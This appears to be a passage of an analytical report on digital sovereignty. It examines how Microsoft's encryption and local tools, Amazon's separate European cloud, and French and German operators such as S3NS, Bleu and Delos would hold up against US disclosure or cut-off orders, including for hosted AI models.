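After step 2, no one can read the letter from Microsoft's stored copy alone, including a thief who steals a disk or a prosecutor who obtains the file by warrant. The ministry can also switch off its device, which makes every file unreadable to Microsoft once the service has no unlocked data keys left in memory.

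The weak point is step 4, when Microsoft's server holds a readable copy. While the ministry's device is answering requests, Microsoft's software can get the letter opened. If an American court or intelligence agency compelled Microsoft to copy data then, the master key would not prevent it. The device would log the request for the key, but it would probably look like any other. The only sure defence is to keep the device switched off, which also prevents officials from reading their own letters.

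Customer-held keys therefore protect archives and backups well, since people seldom open them, but they protect email and documents in daily use much less.

These encryption safeguards offer the least protection when a customer uses AI. An AI model answers a question by turning its words into numbers and combining them with its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. It normally needs the unencrypted words to do this. Methods of calculating with encrypted data exist, but they are far slower than ordinary processing. If the ministry asks a model in Microsoft's cloud how Washington would react to a German tariff, the question is readable on the machine that answers it, no matter who holds the master key. An allied government using an American AGI system would have the same problem with every question it asked.

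### Confidential computing

Confidential computing is meant to protect data at step 4. The processor sets aside a sealed area of memory and encrypts everything in it with a key that never leaves the chip. The program works on the data inside this area, and the data is unreadable to the rest of the server, including the software that Microsoft's administrators use.

The customer also needs to know what program is running there. The chip takes a digital fingerprint of the program and signs it with a key built in by the manufacturer. The ministry's device can check the signature and release the data key only if the fingerprint matches a program the ministry has approved. If someone has changed the program to copy letters, the fingerprint won't match and the device won't release the key. Some AI chips have similar features, so a model can also answer questions inside a sealed area.

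This would be a considerable obstacle to a disclosure order, because Microsoft could truthfully tell the court that it had no ordinary means of reading the data. It still leaves several problems:

- **The program:** A fingerprint proves which program is running, not that it is harmless. If Microsoft wrote the program and the ministry approved it without inspecting the code, the ministry is still trusting Microsoft. It has to decide again after each update.
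- **The chip:** The makers of the main processors for confidential computing (Intel, AMD and Nvidia) are American companies, so Washington can give them orders as well.
- **The building:** Researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from sealed areas, in some cases by attaching equipment to a server's memory. Microsoft controls physical access to its data centres.
- **The metadata:** Microsoft can still see when the ministry uses the service and how much data it sends.

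Microsoft does not yet offer this protection across all its services. One of the October 2026 additions, Azure Confidential Clean Rooms, was still in limited preview. It provides sealed areas where several organisations can analyse their combined data without showing it to one another.

Neither kind of encryption helps against a cut-off, so the ministry would have to store a copy of its data elsewhere beforehand. Microsoft says customers can export their data at any time in standard formats, but after the account has closed, an export would depend on Microsoft having permission to help.

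### Orders to stop the service

In April 2025 Microsoft announced five commitments to Europe. Microsoft describes one of them as a promise to European government customers to "contest any order to suspend or stop cloud operations in Europe". *Technology Magazine (2025)* reports that the company has put its resilience commitments into government contracts, so a government with such a contract could sue if Microsoft complied with an order without contesting it. The promise's wording does not cover private companies, so a German bank would have no claim under it.

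The promise has some value. Microsoft showed in the case over emails in Ireland that it is willing to fight the US government in court, and a government that expects a long public lawsuit might hesitate to issue an order.

But Microsoft promised to contest the order, not to disobey it. Such orders usually stay in force during a challenge, so the ministry could lose access to its systems for months without Microsoft breaking its promise.

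Microsoft also promised, in case it lost in court, to keep a backup copy of its code in Switzerland and give European partners the legal right to use it if Microsoft had to suspend its services. Of all the promises from 2025, this comes closest to ensuring continuity of service, because it does not depend on Microsoft winning. It does not affect whether customers' data can be disclosed, because the code contains none of that data.

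To keep the ministry's email running, the partners would need data centres, the customers' data and engineers who could repair the software, as well as the code itself. Few people outside Microsoft have run a system of that size. Their copy of the code would also have to be recent, or the partners would start with known security flaws.

An export-control order could also require a licence for any further transfer of the code, even within Europe. If the partners received the code only after the order, they might break American law by accepting it. If Microsoft's staff had to unlock the repository, the order could forbid them to. The partners would be safer if they already had the code and practised using it. Likewise, a copy of an AI model's weights in a Swiss vault would be of little use to an ally that needed American permission to open the vault.

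The tools Microsoft announced in October 2026 offer a more practical kind of continuity because customers can run the software on their own machines. Most of them work on Azure Local, a version of Microsoft's cloud that runs in the customer's own data centre. Stanciuc describes two that can work fully offline: Foundry Local, which runs AI models on site, and GitHub Enterprise Local, which helps programmers write code with locally hosted models. Microsoft scheduled both for general release at its San Francisco conference in November.

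This is the most useful part of the announcement for an ally. If the ministry runs a model offline in its own building, nobody at Microsoft can read its questions, and a disclosure order to the company would produce nothing. A cut-off order would stop updates and repairs but would not by itself switch the model off, though the ministry would have to check that the software did not need to renew its licence online. The ministry would also take on more of the responsibility for data protection. For one database product that customers can run on their own machines, Microsoft's terms exclude most data processing from its data protection agreement, but not the processing of personal data it collects for management and billing.

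Frontier Research's *Microsoft Is Putting Borders Back in the Cloud* (2026) distinguishes controlling how a system operates from being independent of its supplier. Offline tools give customers much more control, but customers still depend on Microsoft for new versions. With AI, that dependence would soon matter, because a model that was among the best when the ministry installed it could fall well behind within a year. The ministry can also install only models that developers agree to release for customers' machines, and developers usually keep their most capable models in data centres that they or their cloud partners control.

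## Amazon's separate European company and separate cloud

Amazon opened the AWS European Sovereign Cloud in Brandenburg, Germany, on 15 January 2026. Unlike Microsoft, which keeps its European customers inside a worldwide cloud and restricts what leaves Europe, Amazon built a second cloud with its own machines, accounts and operating staff, and put it under a group of German companies that it owns. American engineers cannot log in to this cloud, so people in Germany would have to carry out any order from Washington, and they might refuse.

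### How the cloud is separate

Amazon plans to invest more than €7.8 billion in the German site (Amazon 2026), covering the years to 2040 (Fröhlich and Söldner, *AWS Sovereign Cloud*). The cloud opened with about 90 services, whereas AWS as a whole had more than 240 in mid-2025. Early customers included the German energy company EWE and a university hospital in eastern Germany. Amazon also plans smaller sites in Belgium, the Netherlands and Portugal, where customers could keep some data in their own country.

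Mogull (2026) explains in *AWS Launches European Sovereign Cloud*, written for the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, that AWS's six earlier data-centre regions in the EU rely on management systems in the United States. The Brandenburg cloud has its own, including an identity system that checks who is logging in and what they may do, a domain-name system that turns web addresses into the numerical addresses of machines, and a billing system. It also issues its own security certificates, which let a computer confirm that it has reached the real service. A ministry that already uses AWS has to open a new account to use the Brandenburg cloud.

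AWS's residency promise is stricter than Microsoft's. If the German economics ministry moves its file on the machine-tool maker to Brandenburg, the letters and notes stay in the EU, along with the folder names, labels and permissions that officials attach to them. In its published contract, AWS (2025) states that employees outside the EU have no technical means of reaching any of this. Performance measurements can still leave the EU, because AWS's worldwide teams use them to plan capacity and spot security problems.

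InfoQ's *AWS Launches European Sovereign Cloud amid Questions about U.S. Legal Jurisdiction* reports that an AWS engineer in the United States confirmed the separation on the Hacker News forum. The engineer could see nothing in Brandenburg, not even in the service their own team develops, and had to relay questions through a colleague there.

European operators also face limits on what they can read. AWS's virtual servers run on Nitro, hardware and software that prevents employees from accessing customers' running programs. The British security firm NCC Group reviewed Nitro's design and found no gaps that would undermine AWS's claims. The review is good evidence about the design, but it does not cover every service in Brandenburg. AWS's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that "many" core services give operators no access to data, which implies that others do.

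### The German companies and their board

AWS European Sovereign Cloud GmbH, a German private limited company, is the parent of three subsidiaries. One employs the people who operate the services, another owns the data-centre equipment, and the third holds the security certificates. Techzine likens the group to an independent company that buys its technology from AWS, but notes that Amazon ultimately owns the group and counts the group's revenue in its own results.

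Customers in the EU sign their contracts with Amazon Web Services EMEA SARL, an Amazon subsidiary in Luxembourg, not with any of these four companies. If the ministry sued over a broken promise, it would normally sue the Luxembourg company.

The German parent has two managing directors, both EU citizens who live in the EU. Stéphane Israël, who used to run the rocket company Arianespace, manages operations. Stefan Hoechbauer oversees governance and legal compliance. He is also AWS's vice president of sales for Germany and Central Europe, so one of the two people who might have to refuse an American instruction holds a senior job in the wider American business.

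The European cloud has an advisory board of five members, all of them EU citizens and residents. Amazon employees hold a majority of three seats: a head of public policy, an engineering director and a senior lawyer. The independent members are Philippe Lavigne, a retired French general who held one of NATO's top commands, and Sinéad McSweeney, a former vice president of Twitter. That is one more independent member than Amazon guaranteed when it announced the board in June 2025, with four planned seats.

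The board has a legal duty to act in the interests of the German company. According to AWS's *Design approach*, the board receives briefings and gives the directors "advisory opinions" on matters such as access controls, staffing rules and the cloud's ability to run on its own. The directors do not have to follow these opinions.

The customer contract gives the board slightly more influence. AWS must give customers 12 months' notice before materially changing the German company's articles of association, which set out the rights of its directors and board. It can skip the notice if the board agrees unanimously that the change would not weaken the cloud's independence or AWS's promises to customers. An independent member who disagrees can force a year's delay but cannot stop the change. AWS can also skip the notice if the change is "necessary to comply with applicable law". The contract does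 not specify which country's law applies, so Amazon could argue that a US order qualifies.

### Running without the rest of AWS

Amazon says the cloud could run "indefinitely" if it lost contact with the rest of the world. AWS may use only operators who are employed by one of its EU companies, work in the EU, and are EU residents or citizens. It is gradually moving to EU citizens only. Authorised employees of the sovereign cloud will have access to a copy of the source code needed to maintain its services. In its June 2025 announcement, Amazon promised "independent access" to this copy, but in the January 2026 version it added that the access is for "exceptional cases", without defining them.

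Amazon's arrangement has an advantage over Microsoft's backup code in Switzerland, because the people who would use Amazon's code already run its system every day. But they work for Amazon, so the company could pressure them more easily than it could an outside partner.

The promise of independence is also limited, because the contract's specific commitments concern the loss of a connection to infrastructure outside the EU, as might happen if someone cut the undersea cables. Amazon would want to keep the service running in that case, but a cut-off order would legally require it to stop. The contract normally requires AWS to give 12 months' notice before closing the region, but if the closure is necessary "to comply with law", AWS has to give only as much warning as is reasonably practicable.

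If the US government barred Amazon from sending anything more to Brandenburg but the German companies kept operating, new features and AI models would stop arriving at once. The ministry could still open its files and send email.

Security repairs would become a problem within weeks. AWS's worldwide teams develop the services, so the operators would have to find and fix flaws in code that other people wrote. The engineer quoted by InfoQ said that, because of the separation, problems that would otherwise take a day or two to fix already "can take a month". The original developers are still available to answer questions in those cases. Amazon's teams in Ireland and Germany, which help develop Nitro and Amazon's version of Linux, could probably maintain both for some time, but 90 services would need a much wider range of specialists.

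Licences for other companies' software would expire at different times. By May 2026 the sovereign cloud's marketplace offered more than 165 products, and an order that bound Amazon might also bind the products' American makers. A commenter quoted by InfoQ asked whether the cloud's own software relies on licences or updates that someone outside the EU could revoke. AWS says the cloud has no critical dependence on infrastructure outside the EU, but this only partly answers the question because it does not cover licences.

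Hardware would decline most slowly. Disks and processors fail regularly in any large data centre, and the operators could replace them from stock or move work to other machines. Eventually they would need new chips, many of them designed by American companies. Customers would probably have less spare capacity and be barred from expanding long before the cloud failed generally. The cloud could therefore plausibly run alone for several months, but it is much less certain that it could do so "indefinitely".

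Independent checks have so far provided little evidence for or against that claim. Mogull reports that a colleague, Chris Farris, tried the cloud on its first day and found several security and management tools missing, including AWS's central system for managing employees' logins. Mogull advised customers to keep their deployments small and to keep critical applications off it unless they could tolerate some downtime. AWS had added the login system by May.

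AWS has also hired an outside auditor to check the cloud's governance, staffing, data residency and technical isolation against standards that AWS wrote itself. In its January announcement, AWS called these standards "independently validated", but in its answers to customers it describes the audit as still under way. Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, contributed to the cloud's design and has promised to monitor how AWS implements it. The most informative test would be to disconnect the cloud for a month and give its staff a serious security flaw to repair without help.

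### A disclosure order to Amazon in the United States

If a US court ordered Amazon to produce the machine-tool maker's letters, the court would probably find that Amazon has "control" of them because it owns the German companies. The American parent would then have to instruct the Germans to fetch the letters, whereas at Microsoft an American engineer might be able to fetch them.

Under German law, the owner of a GmbH can give its directors binding instructions on how to run the business, including on individual decisions. The directors of a German stock corporation run the company on their own responsibility, and the supervisory board can dismiss them only for good cause. Amazon could have made its European company's directors more independent by choosing that kind of company, although a stock corporation can also sign an agreement that puts it under its parent's orders.

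But the directors of a GmbH do not have to follow an instruction to break the law. If sending America the personal data in the letters would violate Article 48 of the GDPR, the directors could refuse, and they and the company could face penalties if they complied. SoftwareSeni, a software company, therefore goes too far when it writes that the German company "cannot refuse its own parent".

Amazon could respond by replacing the directors. The owner of a GmbH can normally dismiss a director at any time without giving a reason, though it may still owe the person a salary. The articles can limit dismissal to cases of good cause, but a sole owner can change the articles. Amazon would have to give customers the notice it promised if it did so. The new directors would have to be EU citizens living in the EU. Amazon employs more than 225,000 people in Europe, so it would have plenty of candidates,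 but they would have the same legal reason to refuse as the directors they replaced.

Suing the directors would give Amazon less leverage. A GmbH can claim damages from a director who breaches their duties, and its owner can decide to bring the claim. Refusing an unlawful instruction is not a breach, so the claim would probably fail if the directors had read European law correctly. If they had misread it, they could be personally liable, and that risk might discourage them from refusing when the law is unclear.

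Their staff would also have to cooperate. AWS says it trains the operators to handle government requests in line with EU law, and that some of them must help review, and potentially approve, any law-enforcement request for restricted data. This makes a secret disclosure harder than at Microsoft, because several people in Germany would have to know. A US gag order might forbid Amazon from warning the ministry, but an American court would have difficulty enforcing that order against a German employee who informed the German authorities.

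Amazon might tell the US court that its European employees had refused and that it could do no more. InfoQ reports that one Hacker News user saw this as the structure's main protection. A judge might accept this for a while if the test were Amazon's practical ability to get the letters. If the test were its legal right to get them, the judge would probably reply that Amazon owns the European company and can appoint directors who will comply, and could fine Amazon until it produced the letters. The dispute would then be between the two governments as much as between Amazon and the court, which could give Berlin time to object.

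Sceptics quoted by InfoQ suggest that Amazon could avoid a refusal by disguising the command or sending American employees to Europe. Sending Americans would break the contract, which permits only staff who are EU residents or citizens. A disguised command is more worrying, because much of the software comes from teams outside Europe. As with Microsoft's Data Guardian, the European staff would have to inspect the code to notice an update that copied files.

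### A cut-off order

The directors would have weaker grounds for refusing to close the ministry's account. Disclosing personal data can violate the GDPR, but declining to serve a customer is usually legal. The ministry might win damages if the closure broke its contract, but a breach does not normally free the directors from an owner's instruction. They would have a better case if the closure broke the law, for example by endangering hospital patients or by complying with US sanctions that the EU's blocking statute covers.

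The structure is more useful if Amazon wants to keep the account open. The German and Luxembourg companies are separately incorporated foreign subsidiaries, so if the Treasury sanctioned the ministry, they might lawfully keep serving it as long as no American employee or system took part. Amazon's separate accounts, billing and support could make that possible, at least until the service needed help from the United States, while Microsoft's shared cloud would make it difficult.

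An export-control order could block that help, though it would not switch off the machines in Brandenburg. Amazon could still decide that letting its subsidiary continue was too risky and tell the subsidiary's directors to stop. The directors would then need a reason in German or EU law to disobey.

### What AWS promises and what customers doubt

AWS answers its critics partly by saying that it has not disclosed any business or government content stored outside the United States to the US government since it began reporting the figure in 2020. It adds that it can answer a request only if it is technically able to, and that the CLOUD Act lets providers challenge orders that conflict with foreign law. One version of the disclosure claim covers only law-enforcement requests, so the figure has the same weakness as Microsoft's assurance to the French Senate.

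The contract allows AWS to move content out of the EU when this is necessary to comply with "a valid and binding order of a governmental body", and the clause is not limited to European governments. AWS must first try to redirect the government to the customer. If that fails, it must tell the customer if the law allows, challenge any order that conflicts with EU law, and disclose as little as possible.

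The separate company gives European staff a chance to notice and resist a US order, which is of some use to the ministry, but Amazon would still have a legal duty to keep trying to carry the order out. Mogull is therefore a little too optimistic in saying that Europeans can use the cloud without worrying about American meddling because its technical, legal and management structures strongly isolate it. Sam Newman, a technology consultant quoted by InfoQ, thinks the arrangement does nothing to stop the US government from getting customers' data, which is a little too pessimistic.

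Airbus, the European aircraft maker, wanted more protection for its most important systems. In July 2026 it chose the French provider Scaleway to host them, starting with 70 applications that ran on AWS, according to The Next Web's *Airbus is moving its most critical apps off AWS*. The contract is worth more than €50 million over up to ten years and covers software for designing aircraft, running factories and managing customers.

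Airbus assessed bidders against more than 150 requirements. Euronext reports that Airbus's digital chief, Catherine Jestin, told reporters the legal requirements concerned protection against the "kill switch" and against foreign laws that extend to Europe. Airbus also judged price and technical quality, so its decision does not prove that AWS failed on legal grounds. It kept AWS for its aviation-data platform and still uses Microsoft and Google office software. Jestin was waiting for European regulators to explain what being "immune" from foreign law means, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Possible breakthrough*.

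Amazon has accepted less control in China, where two independent Chinese companies, Sinnet and NWCD, operate its cloud. In Europe it kept full ownership, which makes the service easier for Amazon to maintain and also easier for the US government to put pressure on.

### The AI models on offer

AWS customers use AI models through Bedrock, which has been part of the sovereign cloud since it opened. The choice of models there has grown slowly. In May 2026 Amazon announced that Nova 2 Lite, one of its own smaller models, would arrive "in the coming months", along with open-weight models from Mistral and OpenAI, which anyone can download and run on suitable machines.

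*AWS, 유럽 소버린 클라우드에 구글 '젬마4' 정식 제공* (최, 2026) reports that Google's Gemma 4 became the sovereign cloud's first open-weight model family in September, so the promised Mistral and OpenAI models had not arrived before it. Bedrock processes every Gemma request in Brandenburg, and does not send any to other regions at busy times. AWS says its operators cannot see the questions or answers, and that it does not store either by default. This is a stronger privacy promise than the ministry could get with a model in an ordinary shared region.

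AWS's ordinary regions got Gemma 4 about three months earlier, according to AWS's *Gemma 4 models now available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026). In December 2025, they had received 18 other open-weight models at once, including Mistral Large 3 and two from OpenAI.

The gap is wider for the strongest models. AiSeek's *Amazon Bedrock adds cross-Region OpenAI model access for Canadian organizations* (2026) reports that by November 2026 customers in Canada could use OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.1 through Bedrock if they accepted processing elsewhere in North America. These models can take in about a million tokens (words or parts of words) at once, roughly four times as many as the largest Gemma 4 model. EUrouter's *AWS Bedrock*, a reseller's catalogue, lists 41 models that AWS can run inside the EU, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The models Amazon announced for the sovereign cloud between May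 and September included no frontier models.

A European ministry can therefore use a much stronger model in an ordinary AWS region and keep its questions in the EU, but it gives up the separate company, staff and management systems. The delay also affects some of Amazon's own products. Amazon Quick, an AI assistant for office work, was still missing from the sovereign cloud's list of services in September (Dina, 2026, *Amazon Quick is now available on desktop*).

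Gemma 4 has one advantage in a dispute with Washington, because the ministry can download the weights in advance and run the model on its own machines without relying on Amazon or Google. Claude's weights are not public. On 2 December 2026 Amazon announced that customers could run Claude in their own data centres using AI equipment that AWS installs and manages, called AWS AI Factories. That would bring a far stronger model into the ministry's building, but the ministry could keep using it after a cut-off only if the equipment and software worked without further permission from AWS or Anthropic.

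## American cloud software run by French and German operators

Google and Microsoft, unlike Amazon, let local companies run their cloud software in France and Germany. Thales operates Google's technology through S3NS. The telecoms company Orange and the consultancy Capgemini operate Microsoft's through a joint company called Bleu, and the German software maker SAP operates it through its subsidiary Delos Cloud. The people who log in to the servers work for companies that neither Google nor Microsoft controls, so a US order to the American supplier does not bind them. But the US government can still order the supplier to stop providing updates and support.

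### SecNumCloud

S3NS and Bleu owe their structure to SecNumCloud, a security qualification that the French cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, awards to individual cloud services. The current rules, version 3.2, are in ANSSI's *Prestataires de services d’informatique en nuage (SecNumCloud)* (2022). Most of them deal with ordinary security, but this version added requirements on protection from non-European law:

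- **Headquarters:** The provider must have its registered office, central administration and main place of business in the EU.
- **Ownership:** No single company from outside the EU may hold more than 24% of the provider's shares or votes, and all such companies together may hold no more than 39%. They may not have a veto or appoint most of the directors.
- **Access:** A supplier under non-European control must have no technical means of reaching customers' data. The rule also covers technical data, such as logs and the identities of administrators.
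- **Autonomy:** The provider must be able to keep the service running with its own staff, or with suitable help from at least two other companies.

The ownership limit excludes any service that Microsoft or Amazon runs through a company it owns, however well engineered it is. In July 2026, Microsoft and the French AI developer Mistral advertised "sovereign" AI on Microsoft's Azure cloud, including a version that works without a network connection. Belfiore (2026) points out in *Non, la "souveraineté" vendue par Microsoft et Mistral n'est pas reconnue* that this offering does not meet the French definition of "sovereign".

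The qualification has become more valuable. *La norme de sécurité SecNumCloud 3.2 devient obligatoire pour les données* (Boero, 2026) reports that an order from the French prime minister in August 2026 made it compulsory for commercial clouds that host the state's most sensitive data. A qualification decision by ANSSI (2025) runs for three years, provided the company keeps its commitments, and states that the service offers protection from non-European law. That assurance is a French agency's judgment about how the company has arranged its ownership and systems, and an American court could disagree with it.

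### S3NS

Thales set up S3NS as a French company under its full control. *S3NS & Sovereignty* (Patience, 2026) describes it as a joint venture majority-owned by Thales. Under the SecNumCloud limits, Google can own at most 24% and cannot veto decisions.

S3NS's PREMI3NS service runs on Google Cloud Dedicated, which Google Cloud describes as a standalone copy of its cloud that is physically and logically isolated from the worldwide one and operated by an independent local partner. According to Cloud Landscape's *S3NS (Thales Trusted Cloud)*, an entry in an unofficial directory, all S3NS staff are French nationals, and every software update goes through a security staging process that Thales controls before it goes live. Thales' *S3NS receives SecNumCloud qualification* adds that S3NS controls operations and access, and can see source code for audits.

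Staging lets engineers run an update on machines that hold no customer data and see whether it does anything unexpected. It works well for catching faults and crude tampering, but it is less reliable against a hidden function triggered by a certain date or customer's name, because a cloud of this size contains far more code than a local team can read.

S3NS received its SecNumCloud qualification on 17 December 2025, after meeting 276 requirements. The qualification covers more than twenty services. Thales' *S3NS announces SecNumCloud qualification for PREMI3NS, its trusted cloud offering* lists early customers in insurance, manufacturing, healthcare and finance. Google and Thales have since announced a similar service in Germany. Google lists it as a preview, which customers can try before the full release.

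Twenty services are a small part of what Google sells, and AI was slow to arrive. According to Patience, the foundations of Vertex AI, Google's platform for building and running AI models, were still on S3NS's 18-month list of planned additions in March 2026. Customers of Amazon's separate European cloud have had a similar wait for strong models.

### Bleu

Microsoft owns none of Bleu. In its merger review, the European Commission recorded that Orange and Capgemini would each hold 50% of the shares and votes, and that Microsoft would license its Azure technology to the venture. Under the plan, Bleu would serve only French organisations that the state classes as operators of vital importance or of essential services, such as power companies and large hospitals.

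Orange Business, Orange's arm for corporate customers, says in a white paper that Bleu has had its own operating resources since its creation in January 2024. Abilian, a French open-source software company that has published unofficial scores for European clouds, describes Bleu's operations as French-only and isolated from Microsoft, but says Bleu depends on Microsoft for its core software and updates.

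The target date for Bleu's qualification has slipped repeatedly. Mobile Europe's *Capgemini and Orange's trusted cloud j-v Bleu begins commercial operations* gave it as 2025, and ActuIA's *Orange Business obtains SecNumCloud security visa for its Cloud Avenue SecNum offering* later gave it as the first half of 2026. By October 2026 the target was the end of that year, according to FrenchWeb's *Microsoft 365 dans le cloud Bleu* (2026), a promotional article by a company that moves customers' email and files to Bleu. Until ANSSI decides, the August order keeps the French state's most sensitive data off Bleu.

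Clapaud (2026), in *Le cloud Bleu est là*, reports that Bleu became generally available in October with several dozen services, and that about a hundred should be ready by the end of the year. The first customers had only just begun to move their Microsoft 365 email and documents.

Orange Business, one of Bleu's main customers, is part of Orange, which co-owns Bleu. Converge Digest's *Orange Business Begins Migration of 70% of IT Infrastructure to Bleu Cloud* (2025) reports that Orange Business is moving 70% of its own IT infrastructure to Bleu. After reviewing more than 400 applications, it decided to keep the highly sensitive ones on Cloud Avenue, Orange's private cloud. One version of Cloud Avenue already has the qualification that Bleu is waiting for, which is a simpler explanation for this decision than a lack of confidence in Bleu.

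### Delos Cloud

SAP owns Delos Cloud GmbH, which sells Azure and Microsoft 365 to German public bodies, according to DATAGROUP (2026), one of Delos's resellers. Microsoft supplies the technology under contract. Delos signed its agreements with Microsoft and the German IT company Arvato Systems in 2024.

The project is behind schedule. Delos Cloud (2024) planned to have Azure services and Office 365 ready for evaluation during 2025, but in November 2025 Techzine reported that the platform was still under construction and had earned no revenue. By June 2026 Delos had 15 partner companies and several pilot customers. BTW Media lists a federal employment institution, a finance and technology project in North Rhine-Westphalia and cultural institutions in Baden-Württemberg, including the state theatre in Stuttgart. SVA, another reseller, says that ministries and state administrations are evaluating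 the platform.

According to european.cloud's directory entry *Delos Cloud*, Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, monitors and controls the traffic that leaves Delos's cloud. This includes telemetry, the automatic reports that software sends to its maker about how it is running. The cloud is also physically separate from Microsoft's.

Delos follows the BSI's requirements for public-sector cloud platforms rather than SecNumCloud, which is a French scheme. In 2024 it promised to meet the BSI's requirements in full. SVA, a reseller, now describes the service on its sales page as compliant with BSI guidelines, but that is weaker evidence than a published decision by the BSI would be.

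### Why a disclosure order is harder to enforce

Suppose the German economics ministry moves its file on the machine-tool maker to Delos, and American prosecutors want the company's letters. A warrant served on Microsoft would probably fail. Microsoft does not own Delos and cannot dismiss its directors, so it has no obvious legal right to demand the letters, and it has no login it could use to copy them. Under any test of "control", Microsoft would have a much stronger argument than Amazon, which owns its German companies outright.

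The prosecutors could try SAP instead. SAP, like Thales and Capgemini, has a large business in the United States, where a court could fine it. But American courts normally have jurisdiction over a foreign company only in matters connected with its American business, and Delos serves German public bodies. SAP could also argue that Article 48 of the GDPR forbids the transfer.

Informal pressure is harder to rule out. SAP sells to the US government, and officials could hint that its contracts were at risk. A state-owned operator, or a company with no American customers, would have less to lose.

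Intelligence agencies might try to hide a copying function in one of Microsoft's updates, as they could with Microsoft's and Amazon's own sovereign offers. But at Delos the update would also have to send the letters out past the BSI. Blocking suspicious outgoing traffic is much easier than checking millions of lines of code, and it works even if nobody discovers how the function got in.

Data can also leak in a more ordinary way, through technical support. If a server crashes and the operator's engineers cannot find the cause, they may want to send the American developers a record of what was in the server's memory. That record can contain parts of the ministry's letters. The operator has to remove them before sending it, or reproduce the fault on a machine that holds no real data, which makes repairs slower.

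Abilian's scoring treats Bleu as shielded from the CLOUD Act by its ownership and French-only operations, but with only medium confidence because the qualification was incomplete. That seems about right for warrants, but local ownership does not prevent American agencies from hacking the data centre.

### What a cut-off would stop

A sanctions order against the ministry alone would cause problems for Delos but would not force it to shut down. Delos is a German company, and Microsoft has no ministry account to close. SAP, fearing for its own American business, might still tell Delos to drop the ministry. If SAP resisted that pressure, the ministry's officials could open their files the next day as usual.

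An export-control order requiring a licence for supplies to Delos itself would affect all of its customers. The machines would keep running, but Microsoft would have to stop sending updates and answering questions, and some effects would appear sooner than others.

Security would suffer first, because Microsoft publishes security fixes every month and Delos would miss its first batch within weeks. Each published fix also helps attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw and use it against anyone still running the old one. Delos could protect itself by closing some services to the internet, but that would make them less useful.

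Ordinary faults would become harder to repair. S3NS has access to the source code, which would help it diagnose a fault, but to fix one, its engineers would also need the tools to rebuild the program, the right to change it and enough knowledge to avoid breaking something else. Amazon's European staff, who have a copy of the code for maintenance, are better placed to make such repairs.

Bleu uses Azure under a licence from Microsoft, and losing that licence would be mainly a legal problem. If a US order forced Microsoft to end it, Bleu might infringe Microsoft's copyright by continuing to use the software, unless the contract covers this case. A French court or an emergency law could probably solve that within France, but neither could help if the software had to contact Microsoft periodically to confirm that its licence was valid.

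Estimates of how long the operators could last are vague. The european.cloud entry calls Delos fully autonomous and says it would keep working without updates in a crisis, but doesn't say for how long. Abilian says only that Bleu and S3NS could run temporarily, and marks these scores as low-confidence. SecNumCloud's autonomy rule suggests the operators could last longer, but no two other companies can maintain Google's or Microsoft's cloud code, so in practice the operators would have to rely on their own staff.

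A reasonable guess is that each operator could provide a usable service for several months, though the risk of a serious break-in would grow from the first missed security fix. That would give a government time to move its most important systems elsewhere, but not to replace everything.

S3NS, Bleu and Delos could test how missing three months of updates would affect their security. Each could leave a copy of its system without updates for that long, then hire specialists to try to break into it. Frontier Research reported that Amazon planned to cut its European cloud off from the company's wider network on 24 October 2026, but a day's isolation cannot show the effect of three months without updates.

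Bleu and Delos may also help other European customers in a crisis. Their staff already run Azure without Microsoft's engineers, so they are obvious candidates to use the backup code Microsoft stores in Switzerland, though they would need far more machines.

### Products that run fully disconnected

A customer can avoid some of these problems by running the software on an "air-gapped" system, which has no connection to outside networks, including the supplier's. Staff check updates and then bring them in by hand.

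Google sells an air-gapped cloud alongside the Dedicated version that S3NS uses. BWI, the IT company of the German armed forces, chose the air-gapped version in 2025. Google offers its Gemini AI models on that version. Microsoft's equivalent is the disconnected mode of Azure Local.

The main cost is in features. Google's air-gapped catalogue is much smaller than that of its ordinary cloud, and parts of Microsoft's were still unfinished in October 2026, as Frontier Research's summary of the company's announcements shows:

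| Feature of Azure Local | Status on 20 October 2026 |
|---|---|
| SQL Server databases | Generally available |
| Virtual machines with confidential computing | Generally available |
| Blob Storage (for files) and DocumentDB (a database for documents) | Entering public preview |
| Switching from connected to disconnected running | Entering public preview |
| Local AI working with locally stored Microsoft 365 documents and email | Preview for approved customers |
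| Several organisations sharing one installation | Planned |

Customers can try a preview, but running a pension system on one would be unwise. A ministry that went offline in October could therefore have had a supported database, but Microsoft's own service for storing ordinary files would not have been fully supported. The ministry would also have been unable to rent extra capacity at busy times or receive Microsoft's warnings about attacks seen elsewhere, and it would have needed its own engineers on call.

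Ducellier (2026) argues in *Microsoft intègre l'IA dans Azure en local* that on-site Azure improves resilience but leaves customers exposed to American law, and that Bleu remains the only sovereign way to use Microsoft's products in France. This is correct under the French rules, and a customer of on-site Azure does still depend on a contract with an American company. But Ducellier overstates the danger of disclosure, since Microsoft holds none of the data on an offline system.

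After a cut-off, both the offline system and Bleu would stop receiving updates, but outsiders could not easily attack the offline one, so it could probably run safely for longer. Bleu would offer more services but for a shorter time. An ally that mainly feared losing access to an important AI system might therefore prefer an offline copy from an American company to an online service from a European one, even though SecNumCloud favours the European service.

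### OpenAI for Germany

OpenAI for Germany was meant to offer OpenAI's models through one of these local operators, Delos Cloud, which uses Microsoft's Azure technology. SAP (2025) announced the partnership in September 2025 and planned to launch the service in 2026. OpenAI said it was for employees of German governments, administrations and research institutions. The service does not appear to have launched by early December 2026, which is unsurprising because Delos was still running pilots that summer.

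The companies have said little publicly about where the model weights would be. SAP committed to adding more GPUs, the processors that run AI models, according to TechRadar's *Germany is getting its own sovereign version of OpenAI*. This suggests that the models would run on Delos's own machines, which would require a copy of the weights in Germany. If Delos instead passed users' questions on to OpenAI's or Microsoft's computers, the weights could stay in the United States, and Delos would be little more than an intermediary.

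Even weights stored in Germany might not be under German control. To prevent theft, OpenAI could encrypt them and use confidential computing, this time to protect the supplier from the customer. OpenAI would then hold the master key and could disable the model by refusing to release the key the next time a server restarted.

Several parties could therefore end the service:

- **OpenAI** could withhold the key, end the licence or stop supplying new versions. The US government could order it to do any of these.
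- **Microsoft** could stop maintaining the Azure software that the model runs on, either by its own choice or under an order.
- **SAP** could switch the model off, for instance to protect its American business.

The German government could keep using the model against Washington's wishes only if Delos had weights it could run without OpenAI's help and SAP was willing to continue. Delos could get that security today from an open-weight model, such as one of those OpenAI has published, but that model would be weaker.

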